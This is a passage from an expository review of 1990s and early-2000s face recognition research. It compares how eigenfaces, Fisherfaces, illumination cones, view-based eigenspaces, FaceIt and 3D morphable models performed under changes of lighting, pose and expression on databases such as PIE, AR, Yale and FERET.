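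Comparing unprocessed grey levels missed all 25 faces when the light changed sides. Each man's image was closer to the images of all 24 other men than to his own image under the other light. The comparison also missed all 25 faces when the viewpoint changed. Belhumeur and colleagues quoted the conclusion that light and viewing direction affect an image more than identity does from a first version of this study, which Adini and colleagues published in 1994. When the men smiled, the same comparison over the whole face missed nobody, but it missed 60 per cent when they closed their eyes and opened their mouths wide.

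Adini and colleagues made 107 processed versions of the pictures. Some were edge maps, which keep only the places where brightness changes abruptly. Others recorded how steeply brightness rises or falls from one pixel to the next, or the output of Gabor-like filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and direction. They also applied a logarithm to several of these. They tried five ways of measuring the distance between pictures, and compared the whole face, the eye region and the lower face separately.

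Most of the 107 versions still missed more than half the faces when the light changed sides. The best missed 20 per cent, or five men out of 25, and in the 1994 version the figure was up to 30 per cent. For each man missed, about 40 per cent of the others, or roughly ten people, were closer to him than his own second picture, so a few chance resemblances do not explain the failures. The best results came from Gabor-like filters that respond to broad horizontal stripes. Filters of the same kind set to other directions missed over 60 per cent.

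Horizontal stripes work partly because eyebrows, eyes and lips run across the face, and their edges come mainly from changes in surface colour, which stay in place when the lamp moves. But the experiment also favoured them. The lamp moved only from left to right, which Adini and colleagues point out affects horizontal features less than vertical ones. If it had moved from above the face to below it, a different filter might have done best. They also chose the best of some 1,600 combinations of filter, distance and face region by its score on the same 25 men, so it would probably miss more than 20 per cent of a new group.

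Very coarse filters missed only 36 per cent, even though the filtered pictures hardly looked like faces any more. Adini and colleagues traced this partly to the outline of the head and the background, which a wide filter blurs into the face. When they cut out the face before filtering, even the best version missed over half, although they acknowledge that the cut edges may have added errors.

Every version missed more than half the faces when the viewpoint changed by 34 degrees. When the lamp moved only from the left to the centre, the best versions missed 8 per cent, or two men, and confused each of them with only one or two others. They also missed 8 per cent when the camera moved by 17 degrees. Adini and colleagues still declined to call the methods sufficient even for these smaller changes, because they had tested only sideways movements of the lamp and camera, and never both at once.

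Processing also introduced new errors. One of the filters for horizontal features missed 34 per cent of the faces when the men smiled, whereas unprocessed pictures had led to no misses. A test that varied only the lighting would have shown the benefit of such a filter without revealing this weakness.

### People looking at the same kind of pictures

For comparison, Adini and colleagues cite a score of above 97 per cent for human observers. Moses, Ullman and Edelman (1994) describe the experiment behind it in *Generalization to Novel Images in Upright and Inverted Faces*. They divided 18 men's faces, photographed in the same way, into groups of three that looked alike. Eight observers learned one group at a time from a single picture of each man, with the camera 17 degrees to the side and the lamp on the left, until they named each man correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. The observers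 then saw each man from five directions under four lightings. They saw each picture for 0.6 seconds and had to say which of the three men it showed.

The first time observers worked with a group of faces, they were right 97.0 per cent of the time from a new viewpoint, 97.8 per cent under a new light and 97.1 per cent when both were new. Moses and colleagues left out sessions in which an observer no longer recognised the learned pictures reliably (10 of 96 with upright faces), and all the results from one observer who did poorly throughout. These exclusions raised the average, but they found the same pattern in the sessions they had dropped.

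The observers' 97 per cent is not directly comparable with the 20 per cent of missed faces. An observer chose among three men and would have been right a third of the time by guessing, whereas a man in the other study counted as missed if any of 24 others was a closer match. Nobody ran the grey-level comparison on the observers' task. It might have done fairly well there too, because the three pictures each observer learned had the same light and viewpoint.

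The same experiment with upside-down pictures is more informative. Turning every picture upside down leaves the pixel-by-pixel distances unchanged, so a program that compares grey levels gets exactly the same score. The observers learned the inverted faces as well as upright ones, but their recognition scores fell to 86.5 per cent from a new viewpoint and 90.1 per cent under a new light. The lamps stood at the height of the face, so the drop cannot come from unfamiliar lighting from below. Moses and colleagues infer that people use knowledge of how upright faces in general look from other directions and under other lights. One picture of a stranger contains too little information for a full model of that person's head, so the rest has to come from experience with other faces.

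### The PIE database

By 2000 researchers could take such photographs on a much larger scale. Carnegie Mellon University's Pose, Illumination, and Expression database, or PIE, contains 41,368 pictures of 68 people, taken between October and December of that year. Each person sat in a room with 13 synchronised cameras and 21 flashes. The flashes fired in rapid sequence, once with the room lights on and once with them off. According to Gross, the team surveyed the positions of the head, the cameras and the flashes with a theodolite, so the angles do not depend on how accurately people turned their heads when asked.

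Gross and colleagues used PIE to test several systems, including one based on PCA. It had several advantages over the eigenface system of 1991. They marked the eyes and the tip of the nose by hand in every picture and cropped the face tightly. They computed the eigenfaces from pictures of half the people under all the test conditions, and tested the system on the other half. They also replaced the straight-line distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared difference along each eigenface by the variance along it. Pictures vary a lot along an eigenface that mostly records the direction of the light, so that eigenface counts for less.

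This system identified 89 per cent of probes when the gallery picture was taken in ordinary room light and each probe added one flash. It identified 61 per cent when the room lights were off, the gallery picture was lit by the frontal flash, and each probe was lit by a single flash. The room lights helped because the flash only added light to the room-lit scene, so each probe contained a copy of the gallery picture, apart from the camera's own adjustments. With the room lights off, no other light filled the shadows, and large parts of the face were invisible in many pictures.

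Gross and colleagues repeated the lighting test on the AR database, which the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona had collected from 116 people in 1998. Here the PCA system identified 81 per cent with a light on the left, 79 per cent with a light on the right and 82 per cent with both.

For head rotation they give exact figures only for FaceIt, a commercial system from the company Visionics. FaceIt was a relative of eigenfaces. It first passed the picture through filters that respond to small regions of the face, then used PCA to condense the result. The gallery held one frontal picture of each of the 68 people, and the probes came from the other cameras under the same room lighting. The nine cameras at head height gave these identification rates:

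| Camera angle from frontal | −66° | −46° | −32° | −17° | 0° | 16° | 31° | 44° | 62° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces identified | 3% | 13% | 75% | 93% | 100% | 93% | 62% | 3% | 3% |

The 100 per cent in the middle is meaningless because PIE has only one such picture of each person, so FaceIt matched it with itself. FaceIt scored 94 per cent on pictures from the camera above the frontal one and 93 per cent on those from the camera below. The difference between 75 and 62 per cent at nearly the same angle is nine people, which may be partly chance in a group this size.

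Given a frontal picture, FaceIt's recognition rates exceeded 90 per cent for head rotations of up to 17 degrees, but at 31 and 32 degrees it failed on between a quarter and two fifths of the people. These figures, from the table by Gross and colleagues, contradict their discussion, which gives rates above 90 per cent at 32 degrees. Visionics claimed that its system could handle pose variations of up to 35 degrees in all directions. "Handle" is open to interpretation, but a buyer who read the claim would hardly have expected so many failures.

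In a shorter paper with the same title, Gross, Shi and Cohn print the same table, but their text places the cameras measured at 31 and 32 degrees at 45 degrees and gives their rates as 70 to 80 per cent. The 45-degree figure probably comes from the planned spacing of about 22.5 degrees between cameras, which would put the second one from the centre at 45 degrees. In the abstract, which fits the measurements better, they report that performance weakens from about 15 degrees and becomes unacceptable beyond about 30.

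FaceIt's accuracy depended on the angle of the gallery pictures as well as the size of the turn. With a frontal gallery, it identified 93 per cent of faces across a turn of 16 or 17 degrees. With a gallery of pictures taken at 62 degrees, it identified nobody in pictures taken at 44 degrees, a difference of only 18 degrees. Face detection was also more likely to fail on side views, but this does not appear to explain the result. For the shorter paper, Gross, Shi and Cohn checked the eye positions that FaceIt found and corrected the wrong ones by hand, and the results were the same.

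Gross, Shi and Cohn also tried storing three views of each person, at −32, 0 and 31 degrees. Between these views, FaceIt identified 91 per cent of faces at 17 degrees and 99 per cent at 16 degrees. Outside them, it identified 35 per cent at −46 degrees and 1 per cent at 44 degrees. They concluded that the three views together did no better than the single stored view that best suited the probe. Turk and Pentland had hoped that a few characteristic views would be enough to recognise a face from any direction between them. These results leave that possible, but each person's stored views would have to extend to the profile.

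None of these pose figures are for plain eigenfaces. For the longer report, Gross and colleagues ran the PCA system on all 13 cameras but published the results as a coloured chart. In the shorter paper, they replaced it with a later variant from MIT that models the differences between pictures of one person and those between pictures of different people. This variant did much worse than FaceIt on changes of pose, even when they marked the eyes by hand, and they suspected that it was extremely sensitive to small alignment errors. FaceIt's figures are therefore better read as a measure of a leading product of the time than of the eigenface method.

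### Two changes at once

All these tests change one thing at a time, and a real camera rarely does. The AR database has pictures in which people wear sunglasses or a scarf, with and without a light from one side. If two changes spoiled recognition independently, the share of faces that survived both would be the product of the two separate shares. The PCA system identified 48 per cent of people in sunglasses and 81 per cent with a light on the left. The product is

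0.48 × 0.81 = 0.39,

so it should have identified about 39 per cent of people with both. Gross and colleagues measured 26 per cent.

Most of the other combinations also scored lower than they would have if the effects were independent. Sunglasses with a light on the right should have given 38 per cent but gave 21. A scarf alone gave 27 per cent, so a scarf with a light on the right should have given about 21, but it gave 11. A scarf with a light on the left gave 21 per cent, almost exactly as predicted. The test group was about 58 people, so the gap between 39 and 26 per cent is seven or eight people. One plausible cause is that sunglasses hide the eyes and eyebrows, so the system has to depend on the cheeks and nose, where light from the side has strong effects.

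Gross and colleagues also tested FaceIt on combined changes of pose and lighting. They stored faces from the frontal camera and the two cameras beside it, under 12 different flashes with the room lights off, and tested on images from two other cameras under the same flashes. They found that the combination could degrade recognition substantially. The better evidence for this comes from the test camera just below the frontal one, which looked up at the face. FaceIt had identified 93 per cent of faces from there in room light, but it had difficulties when the flashes for the gallery and the probe were far apart. This suggests that a small change of pose and a large change of light are harder to handle together than separately. The other test camera stood at 44 degrees, where FaceIt identified 3 per cent from a frontal gallery even in ordinary room light, so pose alone could explain poor results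 there.

### How 96 per cent and total failure can both be right

The largest part of the disagreement between Turk and Pentland and Adini and colleagues comes from what they counted as an error. Let d again be the change that a new light makes to A's picture, and e the difference between A's picture and B's under the old light. Adini and colleagues counted A as missed if, for at least one other man,

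‖d‖ > ‖e‖.

An identification system whose gallery pictures all have the old light goes wrong only if, for at least one other person,

2d·e + ‖e‖² < 0.

Adini and colleagues also used other measures of distance, but the same reasoning applies. In the two-pixel example with a left-lit gallery, A counts as missed, but the identification system still identifies him correctly. A system can therefore identify every face correctly even when every face counts as missed.

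Adini and colleagues' definition corresponds to a mixed gallery, in which only A's stored picture was taken in different light from the probe. Whenever A counts as missed, the system would choose somebody else from that gallery. A gallery photographed in one room in one afternoon contains no such cases, but one that grows over years, with pictures from different rooms and cameras, may contain many. Turk and Pentland never tested a mixed gallery, since all 16 stored pictures in each trial had the same light. Their 96 per cent result depends on that uniformity at least as much as on the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

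How far the light moves also matters. The 1991 experiment's average of 96 per cent combines two pairs of lights 45 degrees apart with one pair 90 degrees apart. If the system made no errors across 45 degrees, its accuracy across 90 degrees could be as low as 82 per cent, assuming that the average includes the training pictures and that each light was used equally often for training. Adini and colleagues moved the lamp from one side of the face to the other. When they halved that change, the share of faces that their best methods missed fell from 20 to 8 per cent. Belhumeur and colleagues later moved the lamp outwards in steps to compare eigenfaces with a proposed fix.

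The PIE results show that a uniform gallery gives a system only limited protection against changes of lighting. The PCA system misidentified 39 per cent of the faces in the dark room, even though it had a uniform gallery and its eigenfaces came from pictures under all the lights in the test. Across 21 flash positions, the change of light must often have made a picture similar enough to another person's to produce a wrong match. With the room lights on, the system identified 89 per cent of the faces correctly, which is not far from Turk and Pentland's figure, also obtained under gentler lighting. Gross and colleagues nevertheless concluded, mainly from FaceIt's better scores, that current systems handled pure changes of lighting well. That conclusion conflicts with the results of an independent test of commercial products.

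The definition of an error explains only some of the results for head rotation. At 34 degrees, Adini and colleagues missed every face when they compared grey levels and more than half with any other representation, while at about 32 degrees FaceIt identified 62 to 75 per cent of faces from a uniform frontal gallery. Beyond 44 degrees FaceIt failed almost completely, although its gallery was still uniform. After a change of light, the probe usually keeps some of the difference between A's and B's stored pictures. But a large turn moves the features to other pixels, so whether the probe is closer to A's picture or B's depends little on whose face it shows.

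### What small, posed databases leave out

The tests used small groups of 16 people, 25 men and 68 people. Identification gets harder as a gallery grows, because each new person could be a closer wrong match, so a rate measured on 68 people is likely to be too high for a gallery of thousands. The groups also lacked variety. Adini and colleagues excluded glasses and beards, and Gross and colleagues could not examine ethnic differences because the people in their databases were too similar in background.

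In the identification tests, every probe showed somebody in the gallery. Most people who pass a camera at an entrance are not on the system's list, and a test without strangers does not measure how often the system would mistake one for a known person. Turk and Pentland's rejection rates come closest to measuring this, but they cover only known people whom the system rejected.

The pictures within a lighting or pose test also came from a single session, so hair, make-up and skin stayed the same. Gross and colleagues measured the effect of this by matching pictures from the AR database with others taken two weeks later. With the three worst conditions left out, the PCA system's identification rate dropped by 18 per cent. This was a larger loss than Turk and Pentland found for a change of lighting, and most uses of face recognition would involve a delay longer than two weeks.

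An average over laboratory conditions depends on which conditions the researchers chose. The 61 per cent is an average in which each flash in PIE counts equally, and the 96 per cent is the same kind of average over three lamps, but no office or street is lit that way. Averages over pose likewise depend on where the cameras are placed. Gross and colleagues point out that security cameras often hang near ceilings and in corners. Two of the PIE cameras stood in the corners of the room to imitate them, and FaceIt identified 6 and 7 per cent of the faces from those positions.

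## Repairs, and what each one did not cover

Each repair of the eigenface method rests on a guess about why the method failed. If the guess is right, the repaired system should make fewer errors than plain eigenfaces on the same pictures. Several researchers who proposed repairs ran that comparison, so their results are evidence about the cause of the failure as well as the repair.

### Fisherfaces

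Belhumeur and colleagues blamed PCA for choosing its directions by total scatter alone. They replaced it with a criterion that the statistician R. A. Fisher had published in 1936, the ratio of between-person to within-person scatter along a direction u:

J(u) = uᵀBu / uᵀWu.

In the two-pixel example, the between-person scatter along (1, 1) is 8 and the within-person scatter is zero, so the ratio of the first to the second has no upper limit. Along (1, −1), the between-person scatter is zero and the within-person scatter is 72, so the ratio is zero. Fisher's criterion therefore picks (1, 1). Both pictures of A get the weight 1.41 and both pictures of B get −1.41, whichever lamp is on. PCA had picked (1, −1), where the weight depended only on the lamp.

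The new direction removes only the kind of variation that the training pictures contain. The earlier probe of A under a weaker lamp, (2, 7), has a weight of −0.71, which is closer to B's −1.41 than to A's 1.41, so the repaired system still identifies it as B. Both training lamps had the same strength, so overall brightness looked like a fixed property of each person. The system also loses any difference between people that resembles a change of light. If two people differed only in how much brighter one cheek was than the other, it could not distinguish them.

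N real pictures of c people give W at most N − c independent directions, far fewer than the number of pixels. In many other directions, each person's training pictures coincide exactly, so the denominator is zero and the criterion has no sensible maximum. Belhumeur and colleagues therefore used PCA to reduce the pictures to N − c dimensions, then applied Fisher's criterion, which yields at most c − 1 directions. For 30 pictures of five people, that means 25 dimensions and then at most four directions. They called the resulting directions Fisherfaces.

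Unlike PCA, this calculation requires each picture to be labelled with the person's identity. In a small experiment, Belhumeur and colleagues instead labelled 36 pictures by whether the person wore glasses. A single Fisher direction then classified pictures of new people with an error rate of 5.3 per cent. PCA's error rate was 52.6 per cent, no better than tossing a coin, because its eigenfaces are the same however the pictures are labelled.

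### Five people under a moving lamp

The main test used 330 pictures from the Harvard Robotics Laboratory, 66 of each of five people, who held their heads still while the lamp moved in steps of 15 degrees. Belhumeur and colleagues cropped the pictures inside the outline of the head. They compared eigenfaces and Fisherfaces with plain correlation and with the linear subspace method, which matches a test picture to the person whose three-dimensional subspace is nearest.

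They ran two kinds of test. The extrapolation test used lighting outside the range covered in training, where the light stayed within 15 degrees of the camera axis. The interpolation test used lighting between the conditions covered in training, which included the same pictures plus others with the light at 75 degrees. The table gives the percentage of errors.

| Method | Extrapolation, 30° | Extrapolation, 45° | Interpolation, 30° | Interpolation, 45° | Interpolation, 60° |
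|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 eigenfaces | 31.1 | 47.7 | 53.3 | 75.4 | 52.9 |
| 10 eigenfaces | 4.4 | 41.5 | 11.1 | 33.9 | 20.0 |
| 10 eigenfaces, after dropping the first three | 4.4 | 27.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 12.9 |
| Correlation | 0 | 33.9 | 0 | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Linear subspaces | 4.4 | 9.2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fisherfaces | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

No method made an error when the test light was also within 15 degrees. In the extrapolation test at 45 degrees, the method using ten eigenfaces misidentified 27 of the 65 pictures. Dropping the first three components reduced that to 18. Those components evidently contain much of the lighting variation, but the 18 remaining errors support the doubt that they contain all of it. Linear subspaces made six errors and Fisherfaces three. A difference of three pictures, from a group of five people, is too small to rank the two methods.

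The interpolation results were more surprising. With four eigenfaces, adding training pictures lit from 75 degrees raised the error at 45 degrees from 47.7 to 75.4 per cent. Random guessing among the five people would give an error of 80 per cent. The same effect appeared in the two-pixel example. Here, the extra pictures contained large shadows, which vary more than anything else, and the few available components were used to describe them. With ten eigenfaces, the extra pictures reduced the error at 45 degrees but increased the number of misidentified pictures at 30 degrees from two to five.

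Correlation discards nothing, so its errors in the interpolation test must have another cause. Its error rate was zero at 30 degrees and 7.1 per cent at 60, both 15 degrees from the nearest training light. At 45 degrees, where the nearest training light was 30 degrees away, the error rate was 21.5 per cent. A training set can therefore span the whole range of lights and still leave gaps where matching fails.

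Belhumeur and colleagues did not report extrapolation to lighting angles beyond 45 degrees, although their collection included such pictures, and they conceded that all the methods deteriorate once shadows dominate. They left open whether Fisherfaces would work on large databases, or when some people were photographed under only one lighting condition. The second question matters in practice because a file of passport photographs usually contains one picture per person.

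### The outline of the head

For a second test, Belhumeur and colleagues photographed 16 people at Yale, ten times each, in a single session in front of a simple background. The pictures varied in lighting, expression and whether the person wore glasses. They tested the system on each picture after training it on all the others.

Fisherfaces misidentified 7.3 per cent of closely cropped faces. Thirty eigenfaces misidentified 24.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent without the first three, even though Belhumeur and colleagues had chosen the number of eigenfaces by its results on these same pictures. Linear subspaces misidentified 21.6 per cent, hardly better than the 24.4 per cent for eigenfaces. Their advantage on the Harvard pictures had depended on only the lighting changing, and a smile moves a picture of a face outside the three-dimensional subspace that holds its pictures under different lighting.

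When the pictures included the whole head and some background, the Fisherface error fell from 7.3 to 0.6 per cent, or one picture in 160. The method had given weight to the pixels along the outline of the head. The outline scores very well on Fisher's criterion because it hardly changes for one person within a session but differs between people. The calculation cannot distinguish an outline that stays the same because of the shape of the skull from one that stays the same because the person had no haircut between pictures.

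Belhumeur and colleagues expected that results on full-face pictures would have been far worse if hair or background had varied, possibly worse than on the cropped ones. All their methods had already done worse on uncropped pictures when the background changed. The lowest error rate in the Yale test, which came from full-face pictures, is therefore the least likely to hold elsewhere.

### Adding shadows to the model

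If eigenfaces fail because they don't model how light falls on a face, more complete models of lighting should produce fewer errors. Georghiades and colleagues tested this with three models. Linear subspaces include only shading, the second model adds attached shadows, and the third also adds cast shadows.

The program built each person's model from seven frontal pictures taken with the lamp within 12 degrees of the camera axis. The lamp can be moved by hand without measuring its position, because the program works out the light directions as well as the face. It treats shadowed pixels as missing data and searches for a surface, with a brightness for each point, that explains the rest. The solution becomes unstable if the pictures are too alike, but moving the lamp too far leaves too much of the face in shadow.

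Even perfect pictures would leave the shape ambiguous, because a flatter or slanted face under suitably altered lights gives exactly the same frontal pictures, shadows included. Georghiades and colleagues resolved the ambiguity using general knowledge of heads: the two halves are symmetrical, the forehead and chin lie at about the same depth, and the depth of the face is about twice the distance between the eyes. The program then sampled the person's illumination cone by computing pictures of the face under 121 lamp positions, tracing rays to find the cast shadows.

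Ten people were each photographed in a dome under 64 separate flashes. This took about two seconds per person, so expression and head position barely changed. The test used the pictures from 45 of these lights. With the head facing the camera and the light up to 25 degrees off axis, no method made an error. In the group with light up to 50 degrees off axis, the method using 20 eigenfaces had an error rate of 25.8 per cent, while the linear subspaces and cones still made no errors.

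On the 140 pictures with the most extreme light, up to 77 degrees, Eigenfaces failed on 106, and still failed on 93 with the first three components dropped. Linear subspaces failed on 21, cones with attached shadows on 12, and cones that also included cast shadows on none. Every system had the same seven pictures of each person, so the improvement came from how each system modeled light. This is the best evidence that the failure on these ten faces came from the missing description of lighting, not from a lack of information in the training pictures.

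### One face space for each view

Rotation moves features to other pixels, so a better model of light cannot correct for it. *View-Based and Modular Eigenspaces for Face Recognition* (Pentland, Moghaddam and Starner, 1994) tried the simplest extension, a separate face space for each direction of the head. The program finds the face space closest to the probe, takes the head to be facing that space's direction, and compares the probe with the stored pictures in that space.

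The first test used nine evenly spaced views of 21 people, from one full profile to the other. The systems were trained on the two profiles, the two 45-degree views and the frontal view, then tested on the four views in between. The separate face spaces identified 90 per cent of the faces, and a single face space computed from all the training views identified 88 per cent. A second test left views at one end of the range out of the training. About 23 degrees beyond the last trained view, the rates fell to 83 and 78 per cent, and at 45 degrees beyond it they fell to 50 and 43 per cent.

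The separate spaces improved recognition a little every time, but both systems succeeded mostly because they had pictures of each person from several directions. Accuracy fell in the same way for both systems outside that range of directions. FaceIt showed the same pattern with three stored views, although its accuracy fell much more steeply. Turk and Pentland's hope that a few characteristic views might be enough holds up fairly well for directions between the stored views, at least with 21 people.

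The number of people mattered less than the change of pose. In the same paper, Pentland and colleagues drew 200 frontal pictures at random from a collection of about 3,000 people and found the right person 95 per cent of the time. An eigenface system was less reliable with only 21 people when it saw them 45 degrees outside its training range.

In a follow-up, *Face Recognition using View-Based and Modular Eigenspaces*, Moghaddam and Pentland (1994) used photographs of 150 people from FERET, a collection made for a US government programme. They computed five face spaces, for the frontal view, two half-turned views and two profiles. The system made one mistake when matching one frontal picture to another. It identified only 38 per cent of people when matching a left half view to a right half view, and 32 per cent when matching opposite profiles. Moghaddam and Pentland had expected more, since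 faces are roughly symmetrical, and blamed asymmetries, hairstyles and inconsistent head angles.

The reported rates for matching pictures from the same side were 82 and 87 per cent for half views and 68 and 70 per cent for profiles. These rates come from a simulation. The database had only one such picture of each person, so the program compared each photograph with itself, aligned once by hand and once automatically. Slight differences in alignment alone made it miss about three in ten people in profile.

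Moghaddam and Pentland report no rates for matching a frontal picture to a turned one. The design has no direct way to do this, because each face space uses different eigenfaces, and subtracting a profile's weights from a frontal picture's would be meaningless. Yet this is the usual task when the gallery consists of identity photographs and the probes come from a wall-mounted camera.

### Light and rotation together

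Georghiades and colleagues already had a three-dimensional surface for each person, so they could rotate it and compute how it would look from other viewpoints. They used 117 viewpoints, four degrees apart, and calculated an 11-dimensional approximation to the person's illumination cone at each viewpoint. To recognize a face, they found the person with the cone closest to the probe image, while also trying small shifts and changes of size.

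The test covered nine poses under 45 lights, 405 pictures of each of the ten people and 4,050 in all. Training still used only the seven frontal pictures per person. The percentages of errors, averaged over all the lights, show how much each part of the model contributed:

| Method | Frontal | 12° turn | 24° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 29.1 | 75.8 | 87.2 |
| Frontal cones only | 0 | 65.3 | 82.0 |
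| Frontal cones, with shifts and changes of size | 0.7 | 15.5 | 48.1 |
| Cones for all 117 viewpoints | 0.9 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

The cones built for frontal faces solved the lighting problem but did almost nothing for pose. They made no errors on frontal faces under any lighting, but after a turn of 24 degrees they did little better than guessing, which would be wrong 90 per cent of the time. Part of that failure came from loose cropping. The team had carefully aligned the frontal pictures by hand but not the others, and allowing for shifts and differences in size cut the error at 12 degrees from 65.3 to 15.5 per cent. At 24 degrees the same allowance still left about half the faces unrecognised, and identifying most of them required cones built for turned faces.

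Each freedom added to the model caused a few more errors on frontal faces, because a model that can shift and turn has more ways to fit the wrong person. Over all poses, the full method's error rate rose from 0.6 per cent with the light out to 12 degrees, to 0.7 per cent at 25 degrees, 1.6 per cent at 50 and 8.7 per cent at 77. In the worst combination, a 24-degree turn with the most extreme light, the error rate was 12.6 per cent.

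The computed viewpoints reached 28 degrees to one side, four degrees to the other and 24 degrees up and down. That range fits the poses in the database, so the results give little evidence of how the method handles larger turns. The method was also slow, taking about 25 seconds to compare one picture with ten people on a 300 MHz computer. If the time grows in proportion to the number of people, comparing a picture with a thousand would take about 40 minutes.

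### Fitting a head to one photograph

Illumination cones need several pictures of each person under different lights. The method in *Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model* (Blanz and Vetter, 2003) needed only one, because it took the missing information from laser scans of other people's heads. Blanz and Vetter scanned 100 men and 100 women and matched every scan to a reference head point by point, so that the tip of the nose, for instance, had the same number in every scan.

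They then applied PCA to the positions and colours of some 76,000 points instead of to pixel values. Averaging two noses at different positions now gives one nose in between, instead of the double exposure that comes from mixing pictures. In this "morphable model", a new head is the average head plus a weighted sum of the principal components, with 99 weights α for shape and 99 weights β for colour.

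To identify someone, the program reconstructs the photograph. A person first marks six to eight points on it, such as the corners of the eyes. Starting from the average head under frontal light, the program draws a picture, compares it with the photograph and adjusts the head and the scene to reduce the difference. Another 22 numbers, ρ, describe the scene, including the direction of the head, the camera, and the colour and direction of the light. The program looks for the values that minimise

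E = E_I/σ_I² + E_F/σ_F² + Σ αᵢ²/σ_S,ᵢ² + Σ βᵢ²/σ_T,ᵢ² + Σ (ρᵢ − ρ̄ᵢ)²/σ_R,ᵢ².

E_I is the sum of squared pixel differences between the drawing and the photograph, and E_F measures how far the marked points lie from the corresponding points of the model. The other three terms penalise unusual head shapes, unusual skin colours, and scene values far from their starting values ρ̄. Each σ sets how much its term counts. Without the penalties, the program could distort the head to imitate a shadow. The drawing includes cast shadows and shiny reflections, which the Lambertian formula omits.

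After fitting, the system discards the scene values and compares only the weights for shape and colour. These weights should not depend on pose or light, but they do a little, because dark skin under strong light can look like paler skin under weak light. Blanz and Vetter therefore measured how the weights varied between pictures of the same person in one database, and discounted that variation when testing on the other. They still needed Fisher's idea of discounting differences within a person, even with an explicit model of light and pose.

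"Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model" tested a model built from scans of 200 heads on pictures of other people. The first test used 4,488 pictures of the 68 people in the PIE database, taken from three viewpoints and under 22 lights. With one side view of each person as the reference picture, the model identified 95.0 per cent. The second test used ten views of 194 people from the FERET database. With frontal reference pictures, the model identified 95.9 per cent, but the lighting changed in only one of the ten views.

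The model averaged 95 per cent on PIE. Even if all its errors had been on profile pictures, it would have identified about 85 per cent of them. FaceIt had identified 3 per cent of the pictures from the outermost cameras in the same database. The comparison is not quite fair, since FaceIt worked from a frontal gallery and without a person marking points, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

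The model did less well at verification, which means deciding whether two pictures show the same person. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of pairs of different people, it accepted 77.5 per cent of matching pairs in PIE and 87.9 per cent in FERET. Under PIE's conditions, a door lock at that setting would reject rightful users more than a fifth of the time.

Fitting one photograph took 4.5 minutes, so the PIE pictures alone needed two weeks of computing on a single machine. In *Morphable Models of Faces*, Romdhani, Blanz and colleagues describe a method that took 30 seconds, but they derived it only for diffuse light, with no lamp shining from a particular direction. The faster method therefore did not cover the lighting conditions that had made the model attractive. Both methods still required someone to mark points by hand.

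A morphable model can also help an ordinary recogniser by turning a side view into a frontal picture. The program pastes the reconstructed face into a standard portrait that has another person's hair and shoulders. This approach helped nine of ten commercial systems in a 2002 government test. Blanz (2006), in *Face Recognition based on a 3D Morphable Model*, reports that the best combination of model and recogniser did about as well as comparing the model's weights directly.

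### Tests that suited the repairs

The main tests of each repair varied what it was meant to handle, and mostly left other changes out:

| Repair | Varied in the main tests | Constant, excluded or not tested | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisherfaces | Light; at Yale also expression and glasses | Pose | 5 and 16 |
| Separate face spaces | Direction of the head | Changes of light | 21 and 150 |
| Illumination cones | Light; turns of up to 24° | Expression, ageing, beards, glasses | 10 |
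| Morphable models | Light; frontal to profile views | Most changes of expression | 68 and 194 |

Testing whether a model of light corrects errors caused by lighting requires holding other conditions fixed, so there is nothing improper about limiting the tests this way. Belhumeur and colleagues say they did not try to handle pose, and Georghiades and colleagues list expression, ageing and occlusion as future work. Blanz and Vetter left out the one FERET view with varied expressions, but they kept 28 people in PIE who wore glasses, which their model could not represent.

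A low error rate is not a general measure of robustness. In the few cases where researchers tested a repair on a change it was not designed to handle, it lost much or all of its advantage. Linear subspaces had error rates close to those of Fisherfaces when the lamp moved, but close to those of eigenfaces when people smiled. The error rate of the frontal cones rose from zero to 82 per cent when the head turned. Nobody seems to have tested the separate face spaces with a moving lamp as well as a turning head.

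Most of these tests also assumed that the face had already been found and aligned. Belhumeur and colleagues warned that the face detectors of the time would probably fail under their most extreme lighting, at angles of 60 and 75 degrees. Even a recogniser that makes no errors on such pictures is of little use if the detector misses the face.

### More pictures or more knowledge

The repairs either train on more varied pictures, as the separate face spaces do, or build in knowledge of how a camera and a lamp produce an image. In the Harvard interpolation test, correlation and linear subspaces had the same 135 training pictures, so their results can be compared directly. At 45 degrees, correlation got 14 of 65 pictures wrong and linear subspaces got one wrong. The only difference was that linear subspaces assumes a weighted sum of a person's pictures is another possible picture of that person,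 which lets it cover lighting directions between those in the training set.

Knowledge of this sort is very useful when pictures are scarce, and galleries in the 1990s were small. Georghiades and colleagues needed only seven frontal pictures to predict 405 combinations of light and pose. Photographing the same combinations would have required the dome and every person's cooperation. But someone has to supply the knowledge, and it covers only what that person thought of. The Lambertian formula, for example, has no term for a smile. Pictures of people smiling contain information about smiles even if nobody understands how a mouth moves, but the method has to be able to use it. Eigenfaces often could not use the information in its pictures, as shown by its higher errors after strongly lit ones were added.

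Fisherfaces fall between the two. Belhumeur and colleagues developed them by reasoning about Lambertian surfaces, but the calculation uses no physical model, only images labeled by person. That is why the method could handle changes of expression in the Yale images when linear subspaces could not, and also why it relied on the outline of the head.

The morphable model combines both routes. It handles rotation and light with ordinary computer graphics, and it learns what heads look like entirely from the 200 scans. All but one of the scanned people were white, and all were between 18 and 45. Based on tests with mixed databases, Blanz and Vetter thought the model also worked well for people outside that group, but they expected more diverse scans to improve it.

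One can also use this knowledge to generate training pictures. In *Component-based Face Recognition with 3D Morphable Models*, Huang, Heisele and Blanz built a model of each person's head from three photographs, then rendered it in many poses and under many lights to train a conventional recogniser. Blanz gives the number as 7,700 pictures per person. The slow fitting happens only once, when a person joins the gallery, and recognition is quick. However, the pictures vary only in ways that the graphics program can produce, so a model without beards or glasses supplies no training pictures of either.

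## Independent evaluations and field trials

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods on pictures they had chosen, and such tests are hard to compare. Delac, Grgic and Grgic observe in *Independent Comparative Study of PCA, ICA, and LDA* that groups comparing face recognition methods published different and often contradictory results. Researchers who have seen the test pictures can also adjust a system until it does well on them. Belhumeur and colleagues chose the number of eigenfaces this way at Yale, although their choice helped the method they were arguing against.

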